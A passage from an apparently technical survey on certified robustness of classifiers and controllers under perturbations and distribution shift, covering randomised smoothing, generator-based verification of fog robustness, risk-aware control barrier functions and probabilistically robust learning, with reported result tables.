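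The adversary can still use its budget selectively, for instance by leaving alone any image that the classifier already gets wrong. Smoothing with a fixed radius does not allow for this strategy. However, the new certificate covers only overall accuracy, so a user cannot tell from it whether a particular image's label is stable. Computing the certificate for CIFAR-10 from 100,000 samples took about 25 seconds.

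Kumar and colleagues also measured distance by the strength of a colour change, with one number each for red, green and blue. Adding noise to these three numbers gives guarantees for visible changes that would be very large in pixel distance. One version of the classifier looks at a single colour channel, picked at random. Its certified accuracy was 87.1% for colour shifts of any size, presumably because rescaling one channel to full brightness cancels the shift. Like the causal predictor, this classifier no longer uses what changes.

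In this case a theorem developed for one problem did apply to another. DARPA's GARD programme partly funded the work and so produced at least one bound of the kind it had promised.

Weber's thesis extends the hypothesis-testing argument behind smoothing further, to training data that an attacker has tampered with and to rotations and other changes described by a few parameters. It also covers quantum classifiers, which need no added noise because their measurements are already random. For shifts in a population, Weber bounds the worst average loss over all distributions within a set distance of the training distribution. This method needs only a model's outputs, and Weber applied it to the language model BERT and the image classifier EfficientNet-B7.

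### A learned model of fog

Fog, unlike a colour shift, has no simple formula, so Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) trained a generator to learn such changes from data in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*. The TaxiNet proof similarly replaced the camera with a network. The generator takes an image and latent variables z and returns an altered image, for instance one with more fog. A verifier then treats the generator and the classifier as one network and checks every z of length up to δ.

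Image generators usually end in a layer of sigmoids, S-shaped functions that keep each brightness between 0 and 1. A generator for CIFAR-10 has 3,072 of them, and existing verifiers bounded them too loosely. Wu and colleagues' program first bounds each sigmoid between two straight lines. If Marabou, the verifier used in the TaxiNet stress tests, reports a violation, the program checks whether the real sigmoids could produce it. If they couldn't, the program adds a bound made of two line segments that excludes the false violation, then repeats the verification.

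They tested each ordinary classifier on the first 100 test images it classified correctly. For fog on CIFAR-10, the verifier proved 84 of the 100 images stable at δ = 0.1, 64 at 0.2 and 11 at 0.5. They also compared training methods on altered MNIST digits, and the table gives the results in per cent.

| Training method | Certified at δ = 0.05 | Certified at δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.2 | 62.4 |
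| Invariant risk minimisation | 91.4 | 37.0 |
| Adversarial training | 91.0 | 73.8 |
| Training on images with the learned change | 97.2 | 86.6 |

Invariant risk minimisation did much better than empirical risk minimisation at the smaller radius and much worse at the larger one. Some of that drop may be because the network it trained is harder to verify.

Here one field borrowed a tool, the verifier, from another. Wu and colleagues use the phrase "distribution shifts" in their title, but this is mostly shared vocabulary, because each of their certificates covers one image and its altered versions. Kumar and colleagues instead bound accuracy under a new distribution.

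Wu and colleagues concede that the guarantee is only as good as the generator. They cite a theorem that a well-trained generator can, with high probability, closely match a real altered image, but, as with the TaxiNet generator, even a small difference can matter. The radius δ is also hard to interpret, since the generator rescales it for each image, and a δ of 0.1 need not mean the same for fog as for rotation. A failed proof is still useful in practice because it produces an image that an engineer can inspect to see whether the classifier or the generator is at fault.

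### Probability in a safety filter

The quadrotor's supervisor and the simpler barrier filters guard against every disturbance in a range. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control Barrier Function using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Chriat and Sun, 2023) replaces the range with a Wasserstein set of noise distributions. Its filter takes the least favourable distribution in the set and averages how far the robot might exceed a safety limit over the worst outcomes, for example the worst 5%. If that average is still within the limit, the robot respects the limit with a probability of at least 95%.

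A barrier condition depends on the rate at which the protected quantity changes, and here that quantity is the solution to an optimisation problem. Earlier work avoided this difficulty by applying the risk measure to the barrier condition instead of to the safety limit, which is easier to compute but doesn't directly enforce the limit. Chriat and Sun differentiate through the optimisation, using a technique that other researchers had developed for neural networks in which one layer solves an optimisation problem.

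This link also involved transferring tools, with some approximation. Chriat and Sun simplify three nested optimisation problems into a single convex one. They offer an approximate version for systems like the quadrotor, where an action changes the position only by first changing the velocity. They tested both versions in simulation.

A filter of this kind quickly becomes more cautious as the designer demands more certainty, because a small error in the assumed noise distribution then has a larger effect. Suppose the real distribution may differ from the assumed one by an average distance of 0.01, and the safety margin falls by as much as the noise rises. If the designer asks for 95% certainty, the adversary will concentrate the whole difference on the worst 5% of outcomes and shift them by 0.2. At 99%, the shift grows to 1.

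The 95% also applies to each moment separately. If the noise were independent between moments and the limit held with exactly 95% probability at each one, the chance of 100 moments without a violation would be about 0.6%.

### Most perturbations instead of all

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, proposed giving up the worst case on purpose. They argue that a few rare perturbations cause a disproportionate share of the accuracy loss and the complexity of worst-case training. Their classifier only has to be right on most of the perturbations around an input. They draw a perturbation δ at random, for instance uniformly from all the permitted ones, and count an image as an error only if

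$$\mathbb{P}_{\delta}\big(h(x+\delta)\ne y\big) > \rho$$

where h is the classifier, y is the right label and ρ is the share of failures they tolerate, such as 1%. The idea has a long history in operations research, where it dates from the 1950s, and in control theory.

In high dimensions, letting a classifier fail on a small fraction ρ of perturbations appears to preserve much more accuracy than requiring it to resist them all. If a flat boundary separates two classes and perturbations have a Euclidean length of up to ε, resisting all of them means keeping an image at least ε from the boundary. But a random perturbation in thousands of dimensions runs almost parallel to the boundary. For images with 3,072 colour values, as in CIFAR-10, about 4% of that distance is enough to resist 99% of the perturbations. For two classes with Gaussian data, Robey and colleagues proved that the loss of accuracy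 shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d in d dimensions for any ρ above zero, but does not vanish when ρ = 0.

Training the classifier means minimising the conditional value at risk of the loss over random perturbations. The same formula, applied to people instead of perturbations, bounded the loss of unlabelled groups in the section on Waterbirds. A theorem from optimisation shows that it is the tightest convex upper bound on the quantity to be controlled. Training needs only random samples instead of an attack, so it takes much less computation than adversarial training.

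The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with changes of up to 8 steps in every colour value.

| Training | Unaltered images | Right on at least 99% of random perturbations | Under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 94.38 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 84.38 | 82.32 | 47.07 |
| Probabilistic robustness | 93.82 | 88.55 | 0.71 |

The new method is the most robust to random perturbations and keeps nearly all its accuracy on unaltered images. It offers no protection against an attacker, because its definition of robustness lets the model fail on 1% of perturbations, and an attacker will look for those. Reducing ρ, the fraction of perturbations on which the model may fail, restores some resistance to attack but lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

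Randomised smoothing uses the same kind of majority vote to guarantee that no perturbation within a certain radius changes the prediction, but that radius would be tiny here. With Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation and 99% of the votes, it would be about 0.04, while changing every colour value by 8 steps is a perturbation of length 1.74.

A worst-case guarantee needs only a set of perturbations, but a guarantee that covers "most" perturbations also needs a probability distribution over that set. Even without an attacker, such a guarantee depends on which distribution the designer picks. For example, changing each colour value independently is a poor model of fog and shadows, because they change neighbouring pixels together.

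Robey and colleagues also claim that their approach needs no more training data than ERM, while adversarial training can need arbitrarily more. Their proof covers specially constructed sets of classifiers, and Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022) showed in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* that the claim fails in general. Ordinary learning succeeds with enough data if the set of classifiers has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the set can label in every possible way. A learning method is "proper" if it has to return a classifier from the set, as training a fixed network architecture does. For every ρ, Raman and colleagues constructed a set with a VC dimension of at most 1 that no proper method can learn under the new definition, however much data it has.

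The sharp threshold at ρ causes the trouble. If the loss changes gradually with the share of perturbations that fail, minimising it on the training data works for every set with a finite VC dimension. Whether tolerating a few failures makes learning easier therefore depends on the form of the tolerance.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) extends the idea from perturbations to environments, aiming for low risk in most new environments rather than the worst one. This approach treats environments as random draws and needs enough of them to estimate how often a model fails. Data from three hospitals, for example, can't show how a model would perform in the worst 5% of all hospitals.
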